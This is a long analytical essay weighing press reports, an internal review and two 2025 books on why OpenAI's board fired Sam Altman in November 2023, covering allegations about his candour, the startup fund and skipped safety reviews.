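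Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) gave the favourable reading in its headline, but its first sentence limited the clearance to wrongdoing that would have obliged the board to fire him. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) gave more weight to the loss of trust. Bloomberg Law's narrower reading is the right one, because the lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct did not require the board to dismiss him, and a board can choose to dismiss a chief executive for much less. The summary contains no finding that he had been candid with the directors or that he had lied to them.

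The review was more useful on the directors' motives than most of the coverage suggested. The lawyers concluded that the charge of a lack of candour was the real reason for the firing, not a cover for something else, as many people had assumed. They reached this conclusion even though they answered to a different board, which had every reason to defend Altman's return.

According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. Taylor told reporters on a video call that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024)).

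This is the best evidence from the period against the idea that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. But, like Lightcap's memo and Shear's post in November, it leaves open whether the directors thought Altman had misled them about safety. Similarly, WilmerHale's finding about investors covers why the directors acted, but not whether the company's statements to investors were accurate. In February The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors.

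After hearing the findings, Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse Altman's return. He regained his board seat, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. It presented both measures as general improvements, but they fit complaints the old board had heard about Altman's outside interests and employees' fear of retaliation.

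Reporters assumed that week that OpenAI was withholding a full report. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, and Bloomberg Law attributed its news to "a report". In its own summary, OpenAI mentioned only "findings" and several briefings to the committee. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the directors who joined after the review had received oral briefings about it, but someone involved disputed his account.

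If the magazine is right, the short public summary may be the fullest written account of the review that anyone outside the law firm received. Without a fuller document, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo could have learned what the lawyers found only from the summary or from what someone told them, so the dispute about the briefings matters.

### Toner's interview

Toner spoke at length on the podcast The TED AI Show, in an episode released on 28 May 2024. She said that for years Altman had made the board's work difficult by "withholding information", misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board", according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Not all the examples she gave were of lying.

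The example that made headlines was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said the directors had not known about it in advance and had learned of it on Twitter. She did not claim that Altman had told them anything false about the launch, and there is an innocent explanation for his silence. In TIME's account, Altman approved the release with a brief Slack message, and the product team described it to OpenAI's head of sales as a "low-key research preview". ChatGPT used a model that the public could already use, and nobody at the company foresaw a million users in five days. Even so, a board whose job was to supervise the release of AI systems could reasonably expect to hear of a new one before the public did.

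The startup fund is a more serious omission. Toner said Altman had not told the directors that he owned it, while presenting himself as an independent member of the board. OpenAI's rules restricted directors' financial interests in the company, so the board needed to know about any that Altman had. OpenAI's explanation that the structure was temporary accounts for the ownership but not for his silence about it. (Hagey would report in 2025 how they found out.)

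Toner's most serious charge about OpenAI's work, and the vaguest, was that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She did not name a process or give a date, and the word "inaccurate" does not establish whether Altman knew the information was wrong. The accusation that he lied to other directors after her paper came out was more definite, and it matched what TIME's sources had described in December.

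Toner also said that in October 2023 two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman, that he had created a toxic atmosphere and that he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and gave the directors screenshots and other documents that, in her account, showed Altman lying and manipulating people. She added that they had since tried to play down what they had told the board. Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, and ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* both led with this part of the interview.

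The Washington Post had reported much of this five months earlier, citing unnamed sources. Now Toner, who had received the complaints as a director, was describing them in public. She had heard the executives' accounts and seen the documents they handed over, but had not witnessed most of the behaviour they described. She did not name the executives, and in June 2024 readers who remembered the March article could only guess that she meant Murati and Sutskever.

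Toner said that no single incident had decided the matter. By her account, Altman had a harmless-sounding explanation whenever the directors raised a concern, and after years of this all four stopped believing him. It is sensible to judge a colleague on years of experience, but very hard to convey that judgment to people who were not there. An outsider who hears four examples can find an excuse for each, as the directors say they did themselves for a long time.

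Toner also said that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers about the firing in advance, because they were sure that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. TIME's sources had given the same reason in December. Toner said that employees had faced what looked like a choice between Altman's return and the end of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose him.

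Vox's reporting earlier in May gave some independent support to the idea that people had reasons to keep quiet. It revealed that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they broke an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Hetzner observed that Toner's remarks might have looked like sour grapes on their own, but they came soon after other damaging accusations. One was from Jan Leike, who had resigned as joint head of the team working on the control of very powerful AI and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about priorities and broken promises of resources, and it does not corroborate any of Toner's examples.

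### The replies from Taylor and Graham

Taylor replied that the new board was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He repeated WilmerHale's list of things that had not caused the firing, and pointed out that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He did not contest any of Toner's examples, and his answer is compatible with all of them. Toner had accused Altman of misleading the directors, and WilmerHale had agreed that they fired him because they had lost trust in him.

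Taylor and Summers also responded in The Economist, where Toner and McCauley had just argued that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. The two men wrote that Altman had been forthcoming with them. Their first-hand account deserves some weight as evidence of how he dealt with the new board. It is weak evidence of how he dealt with the old one, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candour has a strong incentive to be careful with the next directors.

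Toner said that distrust of Altman went back before OpenAI. She claimed that Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, had fired him as its president, and that the managers of Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to remove him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Only Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, contradicted her directly. He denied that Y Combinator had fired Altman. He said that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI, and had chosen OpenAI when Y Combinator told him to pick one.

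Graham was much closer to these events than Toner, who was repeating what others had told her, so his account should prevail on whether Altman was "fired." But Altman's exit was not as smooth as Graham's reply makes it sound. The Washington Post had reported in November 2023 that Graham, Altman's mentor, asked him to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Altman proposed becoming Y Combinator's chairman instead, and announced this in a post on the firm's website before its partners had agreed. They never agreed, and the announcement was later removed from the post.

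The Journal had also reported the two appeals to Loopt's board, so Toner was not the only source for them. Mark Jacobstein, a former Loopt executive, offered a sympathetic explanation of Altman's character, saying that things Altman imagines to be true become true in his own mind. Jacobstein thought this was an extraordinary gift in an ambitious founder. The trait would also make it hard for any board to tell whether a false statement by Altman was a lie.

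### What was public by June 2024

| Claim | First detailed report | Named confirmation by June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported a director's view in order to remove Toner | TIME, 6 December 2023 | Toner, who accused him of lying to directors |
| Senior executives complained to the board about Altman | TIME, 6 December 2023 | Toner; Murati confirmed giving feedback when asked |
| Some of them alleged psychological abuse | The Washington Post, 8 December 2023 | Toner, for what they told the board |
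| Sutskever cited roughly 20 examples of Altman misleading executives | The Wall Street Journal, late December 2023 | None |
| Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Axios, February 2024 | OpenAI, which called this temporary |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned it | Toner, 28 May 2024 | Toner |
| The board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter | Toner, 28 May 2024 | Toner |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner, 28 May 2024 | Toner |

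Four directors had stopped believing Altman, partly because of complaints from his senior staff. Toner, WilmerHale and the anonymous sources of December all agreed on this loss of trust, and neither Taylor nor Murati had denied it. By May 2024, a reader could discount the Q* letter as an explanation for the firing and treat the dispute over Toner's paper as one part of a longer breakdown in trust.

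Nobody had published the executives' screenshots, Murati's memo to Altman or any of Sutskever's examples, and the public did not know that Sutskever had set out his case in a 52-page document. Nor had anyone reported a safety incident with a date and a subject that an outsider could try to check. The first such report came in 2025, in an excerpt from Hagey's book. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, it includes something Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 about the joint safety panel with Microsoft.

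Altman had not answered Toner's examples one by one, and nobody had yet questioned him or the former directors about them under oath. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in May, had spoken about his part only through a lawyer, who denied much of it. The directors had seen the executives' documents, but they also had an interest in defending their decision to fire Altman. WilmerHale's lawyers had read another 30,000 documents but had not published any of them.

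## Keach Hagey's The Optimist: the executives' complaints and the board's evidence

On 28 March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from *The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025), a biography of Altman by its reporter Keach Hagey. Readers could now follow the directors' case as a sequence of events in which named people told each other specific things that others could confirm or deny. The full book came out on 20 May.

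The publisher has given the number of interviews as more than 200 in one description and more than 250 in another. According to the second description, Hagey spoke to Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, colleagues and investors, and spent hours with Altman himself. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* described the book as more or less "the authorised version", though not a hagiography. Altman's cooperation gave Hagey his side of many events and makes the damaging parts harder to dismiss as the work of his enemies, though he doesn't necessarily accept those parts.

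Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders for her account of the firing, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. She narrates most of it scene by scene, without saying who described each scene to her, so readers have to infer the likely source from who was present. They can often do this because many of the important conversations had only two participants, but they can't tell whether Hagey heard about a conversation from one of them, from both, or from someone they told.

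### What Altman told the board about safety reviews

The first incident concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the DSB, OpenAI's joint review panel with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, added in 2026 that Toner had asked for the documentation and found no approval for the most controversial features.

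Nobody had published this allegation before. It is probably one of the occasions Toner had in mind in her 2024 interview, when she gave no example of inaccurate safety information. She is the obvious source, since she was on the board that heard Altman's statement and then looked into it herself. The allegation is also one of the easiest to check, because somebody at OpenAI or Microsoft should have a record of which features the panel approved. That record would not show whether Altman knew he was wrong. He may have repeated what a colleague told him, though a chief executive should make sure a safety review is complete before assuring the board that it is.

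The second incident was in India, where Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing without the panel's approval. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors but had not told them about this. According to the New Yorker's later account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took McCauley aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach".

Parts of this story had been public since February 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Microsoft's chatbot, code-named Sydney, months before it became notorious in the United States for telling a newspaper columnist it loved him. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Outsiders could therefore know about the test, but not that it had skipped a review.

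Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, raised the missing review in a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald carried. He said that some employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not get the panel's approval first. His account was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and predicted that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

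Hagey backed up a claim that Microsoft had denied, and added that Altman had not told the board about the test, which is the part that matters for the firing. Accounts differ on how much he was to blame. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) listed among the excerpt's key facts that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* accuses him only of failing to tell the directors about it. This narrower charge has better support, and Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test.

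Even the narrower charge holds only if Altman knew about the test when he briefed the board. He probably did, because an ordinary employee knew enough to ask a director about it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". His account is first-hand evidence of the company's attitude, but not of what Altman knew.

### How the directors found out about the fund

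Toner had said that Altman never told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and Hagey explained how they found out. In the summer of 2023, according to Al-Sibai's summary, a director learned by chance that the fund was not paying out to the investors who might have expected to benefit. The board then spent months trying to find out why before discovering that Altman owned the fund, which was worth $175 million.

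The months of questions make the episode look worse for Altman than it did in Toner's interview. Directors asked about the fund and still could not get a straight answer, so forgetting to mention a piece of paperwork, or thinking it too dull for a board meeting, no longer explains what happened. Al-Sibai calls the failure to answer "obfuscation", but it is not clear how much of it came from Altman and how much from staff who may not have known the answer.

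Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. He also said he owned it for tax reasons, according to thezvi. OpenAI had earlier said the reason was speed, and both explanations could be true.

Hagey said in an interview that the directors had believed the fund was part of OpenAI, according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a summary the site labels as AI-assisted. The summary connects their alarm to Altman's testimony to Congress that he had no financial stake in the company. That testimony may have been accurate if he made no money from the fund.

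### Sutskever's call and Murati's account

Soon after the directors learned who owned the fund, Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did. He suggested that she talk to Murati but did not tell her what was on his mind.

Murati then told Toner that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed, and that Altman let him. By her account, after she gave Altman critical feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she said she would not share the feedback with the board. She told Toner that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would "undermine you or destroy your credibility". Transformer's *Book Review* quotes this from the book, along with Sutskever's allegation that Brockman had a pattern of "bullying".

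Some of this confirmed the New York Times report of March 2024 on Murati's complaints. The meetings with human resources and the difficulty with Brockman were new. Only Murati and Toner took part in the conversation, so the account of it must have originally come from one of them. thezvi, who admitted having no inside knowledge, presumed that Murati had also been an important source for the article.

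Hagey's account also supports two parts of Murati's reply to that report. Toner spoke to Murati on Sutskever's advice, which supports Murati's claim that the board came to her. The story about human resources supports her claim that Altman already knew her criticisms, since he could hardly have worried about her repeating feedback he had never heard.

Murati also supplied screenshots of messages from Slack, the company's internal chat system. One of them, the best single piece of evidence in Hagey's account, shows Altman telling Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, did not need to go before the DSB. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

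This was also new, and it is stronger than most of the allegations because Altman's side of it was in writing and doesn't depend on a director's memory of a meeting. The remaining doubt is whether the lawyer made some looser remark that Altman took as permission. thezvi thought the decision not to send GPT-4 Turbo to the panel "was not crazy", but found it highly unacceptable to misreport a lawyer's opinion. Altman sent the message to an executive, not the board, so by itself it doesn't show a lack of candour with directors. It does suggest that he could be just as unreliable about safety reviews with the person in charge of the technology.

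According to Transformer, the book shows that Murati and Sutskever instigated the move against Altman, though people had commonly assumed that the independent directors did. This corrects the November 2023 stories about Toner and effective altruism. The description fits Sutskever better than Murati, who seems to have become involved because he sent Toner to her. It is also hard to reconcile with his lawyer's statement that he had not approached the board about Altman. He may not have presented a case to the directors at that stage, but he did call Toner and tell her to ask Murati.

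Murati had earlier distanced herself from what she told the directors, but IBTimes UK reported in 2026 that she told The New Yorker she had shared what she was seeing with the board and stood by it.

### The PDFs and the alleged lie about McCauley

After Toner talked with Murati, Sutskever told Toner about his own, similar concerns. Summaries of the excerpt differ on when he had turned against Altman. thezvi says it was when Altman promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki that they could direct the company's research, and OpenAI lost months of work as a result. Al-Sibai writes that Sutskever had been waiting for years for the right moment and thought the trouble over the fund might be it. If he had waited for years, he is less likely to have acted out of annoyance over Pachocki's promotion.

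Sutskever and Murati then sent the independent directors long PDF files of evidence, using a Gmail feature that makes messages expire. By thezvi's summary, Hagey raised the number of Sutskever's examples from the roughly 20 known since 2023 to dozens, mostly backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack account. (In a later deposition Sutskever described how he put his document together.)

The expiring emails were a new detail, and they partly explain why nobody outside the company had seen the files. Transformer quotes Hagey as writing that Sutskever "was terrified of what would happen if Altman found out" about the talks with the board. His precautions are good evidence that he was afraid, but they don't show whether he had reason to be. They also made the evidence harder to show to employees, lawyers or the public later, because the messages deleted themselves.

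One of the alleged lies was to Sutskever. According to Hagey, Altman told him that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of her paper, when McCauley had not said this. The outline of the incident had been public since December 2023, and Hagey identified Sutskever as the listener. By her account, Sutskever had collected other people's complaints and had also heard first-hand what directors considered an attempt to deceive them.

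thezvi, noting that "egregious" was Hagey's own word for this lie, thought the lie was enough on its own to require Altman's dismissal. If the account is right, it is certainly the most serious of the allegations about the board, because Altman was trying to change who supervised him by misinforming the supervisors about each other. The allegation depends on two private conversations, though. Altman and McCauley would know what she had said to him, and Altman and Sutskever would know what he passed on. If McCauley had merely sounded unhappy about the paper, Altman might have exaggerated without inventing anything, which would fit his side's position that he was clumsy but not manipulative.

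The fight over Toner's seat was part of what Hagey, speaking to TWiT, called "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board". She said Altman often rejected candidates and proposed his friends, which helps to explain why the directors could not fill the empty seats. thezvi found it strange that Altman had let three directors who supported him leave without first securing replacements, and called this "a truly epic level of incompetence".

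### Why the directors moved quickly

The four directors discussed Altman in secret video calls without him or Brockman. They did not entirely trust each other. Al-Sibai reports that the independent directors told Sutskever they had worried Altman had sent him as a spy to test their loyalty. On Thursday 16 November, all four directors voted by video to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board.

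Hagey confirmed that the directors kept the plan secret because they feared what Altman would do. In a passage of the excerpt that Reece (2025) reproduced, she wrote that they had "banked on Murati calming employees while they searched for a CEO". The directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had provided some of their most detailed evidence. But Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the whole executive team would quit.

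For thezvi, this was "the big new fact" in the article. It makes the directors' plan look less reckless than it had in November 2023, since they had some reason to expect help from Murati, whom they put in charge. But they did little to secure that help, and did not tell her why they had fired Altman even as they asked her to replace him. thezvi pointed out that a wish to protect Murati cannot explain keeping the reasons from her.

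### How informed readers judged the account

Casey Newton headlined his Platformer article *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*. Below the headline, he called the book the most thorough explanation so far and asked whether it would have mattered at the time. Transformer wrote that Hagey's book and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published the same day, had "finally put the matter to rest". thezvi wrote that most of the important remaining questions were "now definitively answered".

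thezvi had argued since 2023 that Altman's conduct justified the firing, and was pleased to see the argument confirmed. The claim holds up well for the directors' motives. Before March 2025 an outsider knew that four people had stopped believing Altman, and afterwards could see which statements had made them stop. But thezvi went further, and wrote that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were "outright lying" about what happened.

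The directors could also have been honest but misread some of the incidents. Or they could have been right about all of them without having to fire Altman, which is roughly what WilmerHale's lawyers concluded. thezvi also pasted the article into Claude 3.7, an AI model from Anthropic, and reported getting the same answer, that the firing was justified. A reader replied that a question asked that way would get a "yes" whatever the article contained.

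The mathematician Haggstrom (2025), in *On Sam Altman*, found the book boring and thought that people who had followed AI closely would learn very little from its chapters on OpenAI. That is fair for the outline of the story, most of which had leaked by the middle of 2024. But he undervalues the details about the GPT-4 approvals and the message about the lawyer, which gave outsiders something specific to check for the first time.

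Farrow disagreed with thezvi. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview about his own investigation, he praised Hagey and Hao but said there had still not been "a definitive understanding" of the matter. He had an interest in saying so, but he also had a point, since in 2025 the public had read only descriptions of the executives' documents.

Readers also differed on how much Hagey excuses Altman's behaviour. The Economist thought she explained away some of it as dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast. Transformer found the book "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word", especially on the agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising OpenAI. The kindest explanation in the book comes from a Y Combinator partner, who called Altman moral but bad at communicating and said "sometimes he moves so quickly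 that he breaks trust".

That could account for the fund, and perhaps for the two people who thought they had the same job. It is a less convincing explanation for the message about the lawyer or the alleged remark about McCauley, where Altman is accused of misreporting what someone else had said. Hagey also added detail to the old complaints from Loopt, where much of the senior management told its board that Altman sometimes said things that weren't true, and a dozen leaders later asked for a new chief executive. The Economist's review states that Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator, fired Altman from there. Her husband and co-founder, Paul Graham, had rejected the word "fired" in 2024.

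### Was the firing about safety?

thezvi drew a second conclusion from the excerpt, that the firing "wasn't about EA, 'the safety people' or existential risk". On this reading the directors removed Altman for ordinary misconduct, and his allies spread the story of a plot by people afraid of AI. Hagey opens the excerpt with a private dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman about the influence of effective altruists at OpenAI. thezvi worried that many readers would stop there and get the wrong idea. The fear was reasonable: The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* put the dinner in its headline.

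Accounts of interviews with Hagey cite both conflict within OpenAI and the directors' sense that they had been misled. The notes for an episode of the podcast Keen On America attribute the firing to tension between safety advocates and commercial interests, but also report that the board believed it saw "a pattern of deliberate deception". TWiT's summary lists the struggle over board seats first, then specific occasions when the directors felt misled.

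Much of the evidence supports thezvi's view. The fund, the meetings with human resources, the double promise about research and the alleged lie about McCauley would have been just as serious at a company that had nothing to do with AI. The GPT-4 approvals and the test in India dated from about a year before the firing, and the board did not remove anyone over them at the time. Neither complaint was that OpenAI should have stopped selling GPT-4.

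Yet three of the incidents (the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the message about GPT-4 Turbo) concern whether a model had gone through the safety review that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on. The directors did not sit on the review panel and depended largely on Altman to tell them what it had approved. If they could not believe him about that, they had no reliable way of knowing whether OpenAI was following its own rules. The danger of skipping the reviews is a separate question. thezvi speculates that the test in India may have affected every later AI model, because accounts of Sydney's behaviour ended up in their training data, but nobody on the board could have known that in 2022.

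The people who voted for the firing linked honesty and safety more closely than thezvi does. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, as Robison reported, that the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", which was to make AGI safe and beneficial. Sutskever wrote, in a passage The New Yorker published in 2026, that conduct like Altman's "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

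Dishonesty was essential to the directors' case in a way that safety was not. If Altman had told them plainly that the panel had approved one feature out of three, and that Microsoft had gone ahead in India without permission, they would have had a safety problem to deal with but probably no reason to fire him. Had every review gone perfectly, they might well still have fired him for misleading them about the fund and about McCauley. Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety, though, and safety was a large part of why the directors thought the dishonesty mattered.

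The argument is partly about what "safety" means. Hagey told TWiT's hosts that the term was slippery at OpenAI, and recalled that Altman had once defined AI safety as a world in which things are better with AI than they would have been without it. A missed review in India was a safety matter under the rules OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft, but hardly one under Altman's definition.

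## Karen Hao's Empire of AI: the same events without Altman's cooperation

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published on the same day as Hagey's biography, tells much the same story of the firing, but Hao wrote it without Altman's cooperation. Most of what she adds is about Sutskever and Murati in the weeks before the vote, and about the staff afterwards.

### Reporting from outside the company

According to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for three years after she wrote the first major profile of the company for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at the company's headquarters for the book, but later withdrew the invitation. Altman also would not speak to her, and he has criticised the book on social media.

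Hao's book draws on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people", according to a passage from it quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. Big Think described these people as employed by or close to OpenAI, which overstates how many knew the company from the inside. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that 90 were current or former OpenAI people and another 40 had worked at companies such as Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others were data workers in Kenya or activists in Chile. Few of the 90 can have witnessed the directors' discussions, which involved only a handful of people. Hao also used company memos and Slack messages.

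Without Altman's cooperation, Hao had less of his side of the most important private conversations, but she also had no access to lose by offending him. She and Hagey seem to have relied largely on the same sources, so agreement between their books is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

### Sutskever in the summer of 2023

The Atlantic published an excerpt that May, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length. The excerpt opens in the summer of 2023, when Sutskever was telling a group of new researchers what would happen "once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. He said governments would badly want the technology and its core scientists would need protection, but nobody would have to go in.

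A researcher who was in the room described the exchange to Hao, and two other people confirmed that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's doctoral supervisor, was one of two sources who told her that Sutskever thought AGI was imminent. By then Sutskever was spending half his time on safety. Deck notes that at two company retreats he burned a wooden figure representing a deceitful superintelligence.

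The excerpt also gives a more practical explanation for Sutskever's turn against Altman than the apocalyptic fear these scenes suggest. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) put the bunker in their headline, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, but people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told Hao that he had lost faith in OpenAI's ability to reach AGI, or to be responsible for it, with Altman in charge. He believed Altman's behaviour was slowing down research and ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. His concern about slow research suggests that his main aim was not to slow AI down.

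That autumn Sutskever told three directors that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". According to the summary *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), the New Yorker's investigation has him saying almost the same words to one director. The small differences suggest that somebody was recalling the remark from memory, and Sutskever may have made it more than once. The remark is good evidence of what he had concluded, but it doesn't explain why. Fortune (2025) also credits Hao's Atlantic article with reporting that Murati questioned whether Altman was the right person to lead the company to AGI.

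### Murati, Sutskever and the directors

Murati was the first to approach a director, according to an unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki. The summary's wording is not necessarily Hao's. In late September 2023, Murati met Toner for coffee in Washington and gave her what seemed a routine update on models and money. Murati also said that Altman was pushing the company to release products so fast that something bad could happen. Toner did not yet realize how serious the warning was.

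Sutskever then contacted Toner himself for the first time. He spoke in hints, telling her that the board needed better information and that if he were more explicit, she would understand at once why he was being careful.

Murati became more direct in later conversations. One of her main complaints, which had not appeared in the earlier leaks, was that she would work out what OpenAI could realistically deliver to Microsoft, then discover that Altman had privately promised more, or promised it sooner. Her staff had to rush to meet his commitments. She told the directors that Musk was erratic but made his reasoning clear, whereas she often couldn't tell whether Altman's sudden changes of direction came from good judgment or a hidden tactic. She also advised Toner to make sure the board got information from people other than Altman.

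Chief executives often overpromise to business partners, and few boards would fire one for it. The complaint mattered more here because it came from the executive who ran the company from day to day. If that executive could not find out what Altman had agreed to, the part-time directors had little hope of doing so.

Toner first suggested clearer performance targets, gradual reforms and more oversight. Sutskever thought Altman would meet any formal target and carry on as before. Hao's account does not rebut WilmerHale's criticism that the directors made no full inquiry, but it shows that one of them first considered measures short of firing Altman.

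In late October Altman called Toner to complain about her paper. Sutskever checked with McCauley and found that she had not made the remark about Toner that Altman had attributed to her. Hagey had identified Sutskever as the person Altman allegedly misled, and Hao adds that Sutskever checked the claim with McCauley. This strengthens the allegation considerably, because Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said, but it is still their word against Altman's. According to the wiki, the directors did confront Altman with one of the alleged lies and found his explanation weak.

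After that the three independent directors met almost daily. Sutskever already wanted Altman gone, but he stayed out of their main discussions so they would not feel he was manipulating them. The independent directors had their own grievances, including the startup fund. Hao also reports that Altman had tried to get D'Angelo off the board. If so, at least two of the three had reason to think Altman was trying to choose his own supervisors. This might explain D'Angelo's vote, which the theory that effective altruism was behind the firing had never explained.

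Another grievance was that Altman had not told them about a breach of the DSB's procedures. This is probably the test in India that Hagey described, although the wiki calls it the "Microsoft Developer Sandbox breach". The Atlantic excerpt goes further and describes Altman, shortly before his removal, as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". "Seemingly" matters because a skipped review could also result from haste or a misunderstanding.

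Altman's sister, Annie, had publicly accused him of sexually abusing her in childhood, which he and the rest of his family deny. Hao reports that Sutskever already distrusted Altman when he learned of the accusations. Sutskever did not claim to know what had happened, but thought it might fit a pattern. When Toner asked Murati about the accusations, Murati said she had no direct knowledge, and Toner replied that the board could not judge a private family history. The accusations may have hardened Sutskever's view of Altman, but Hao does not present them as a reason for the independent directors' decision to fire him.

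The evidence that Sutskever and Murati handed over recorded contradictions and skipped processes, but no single item was decisive. The directors believed that Altman avoided written records, and Transformer concluded from the two books that he was "savvy enough to never leave a fully-smoking gun on the table". He may have been, but decisive evidence would also be missing if he had done nothing so serious. The better argument for the directors is that several senior people, from both the safety and product sides of the company, described the same behaviour.

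### The staff's view of the crisis

OpenAI's employees learned of the firing at almost the same time as everyone else. Without an explanation, they guessed that Altman was running for office, or that there was a personal scandal or a conflict of interest. At a staff meeting, Sutskever and Murati repeated the board's phrase about candour and gave no details. Hao treats this meeting as the moment when the board lost the employees' support.

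Over the weekend employees rallied to Altman, partly out of loyalty and partly because they feared that the research teams would break up and their shares would lose their value. Jason Kwon and Anna Makanju pressed the directors for evidence and got none. Sutskever, faced with the possible collapse of the company, began pleading with the other directors to reconsider. His public regret two days later is therefore weak evidence that he no longer believed his case against Altman. He may only have decided that acting on it would do too much damage.

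Employees came to call the episode "The Blip". At a staff meeting in December, Altman looked shaken and Sutskever was absent. Many of the people most worried about catastrophic risks from AI left OpenAI over the following months.

In the spring of 2024, during the scandal over departing employees' equity, Altman conceded to staff that the problem was broader and older than the company's leaders had first claimed. Some of the employees who had stayed began to wonder whether the old board had been right about him. This weakens Taylor's appeal to the share of staff who had asked for Altman's return in November 2023, because opinion among them later shifted.

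OpenAI also tried to bring Sutskever back after he left. He was willing to consider returning if the company faced up to its internal problems, but the effort collapsed within a day.

### Where Hao and Hagey differ

Hagey's account of the process begins with Sutskever's call to Toner, and Hao's begins with Murati's coffee in Washington. Both can be right, since Murati said little over coffee and a writer could easily leave it out. But the order affects whether Murati's March 2024 statement that she had only answered the board's questions was accurate. Hagey's version supports that statement, while in Hao's she volunteered a warning before anyone asked.

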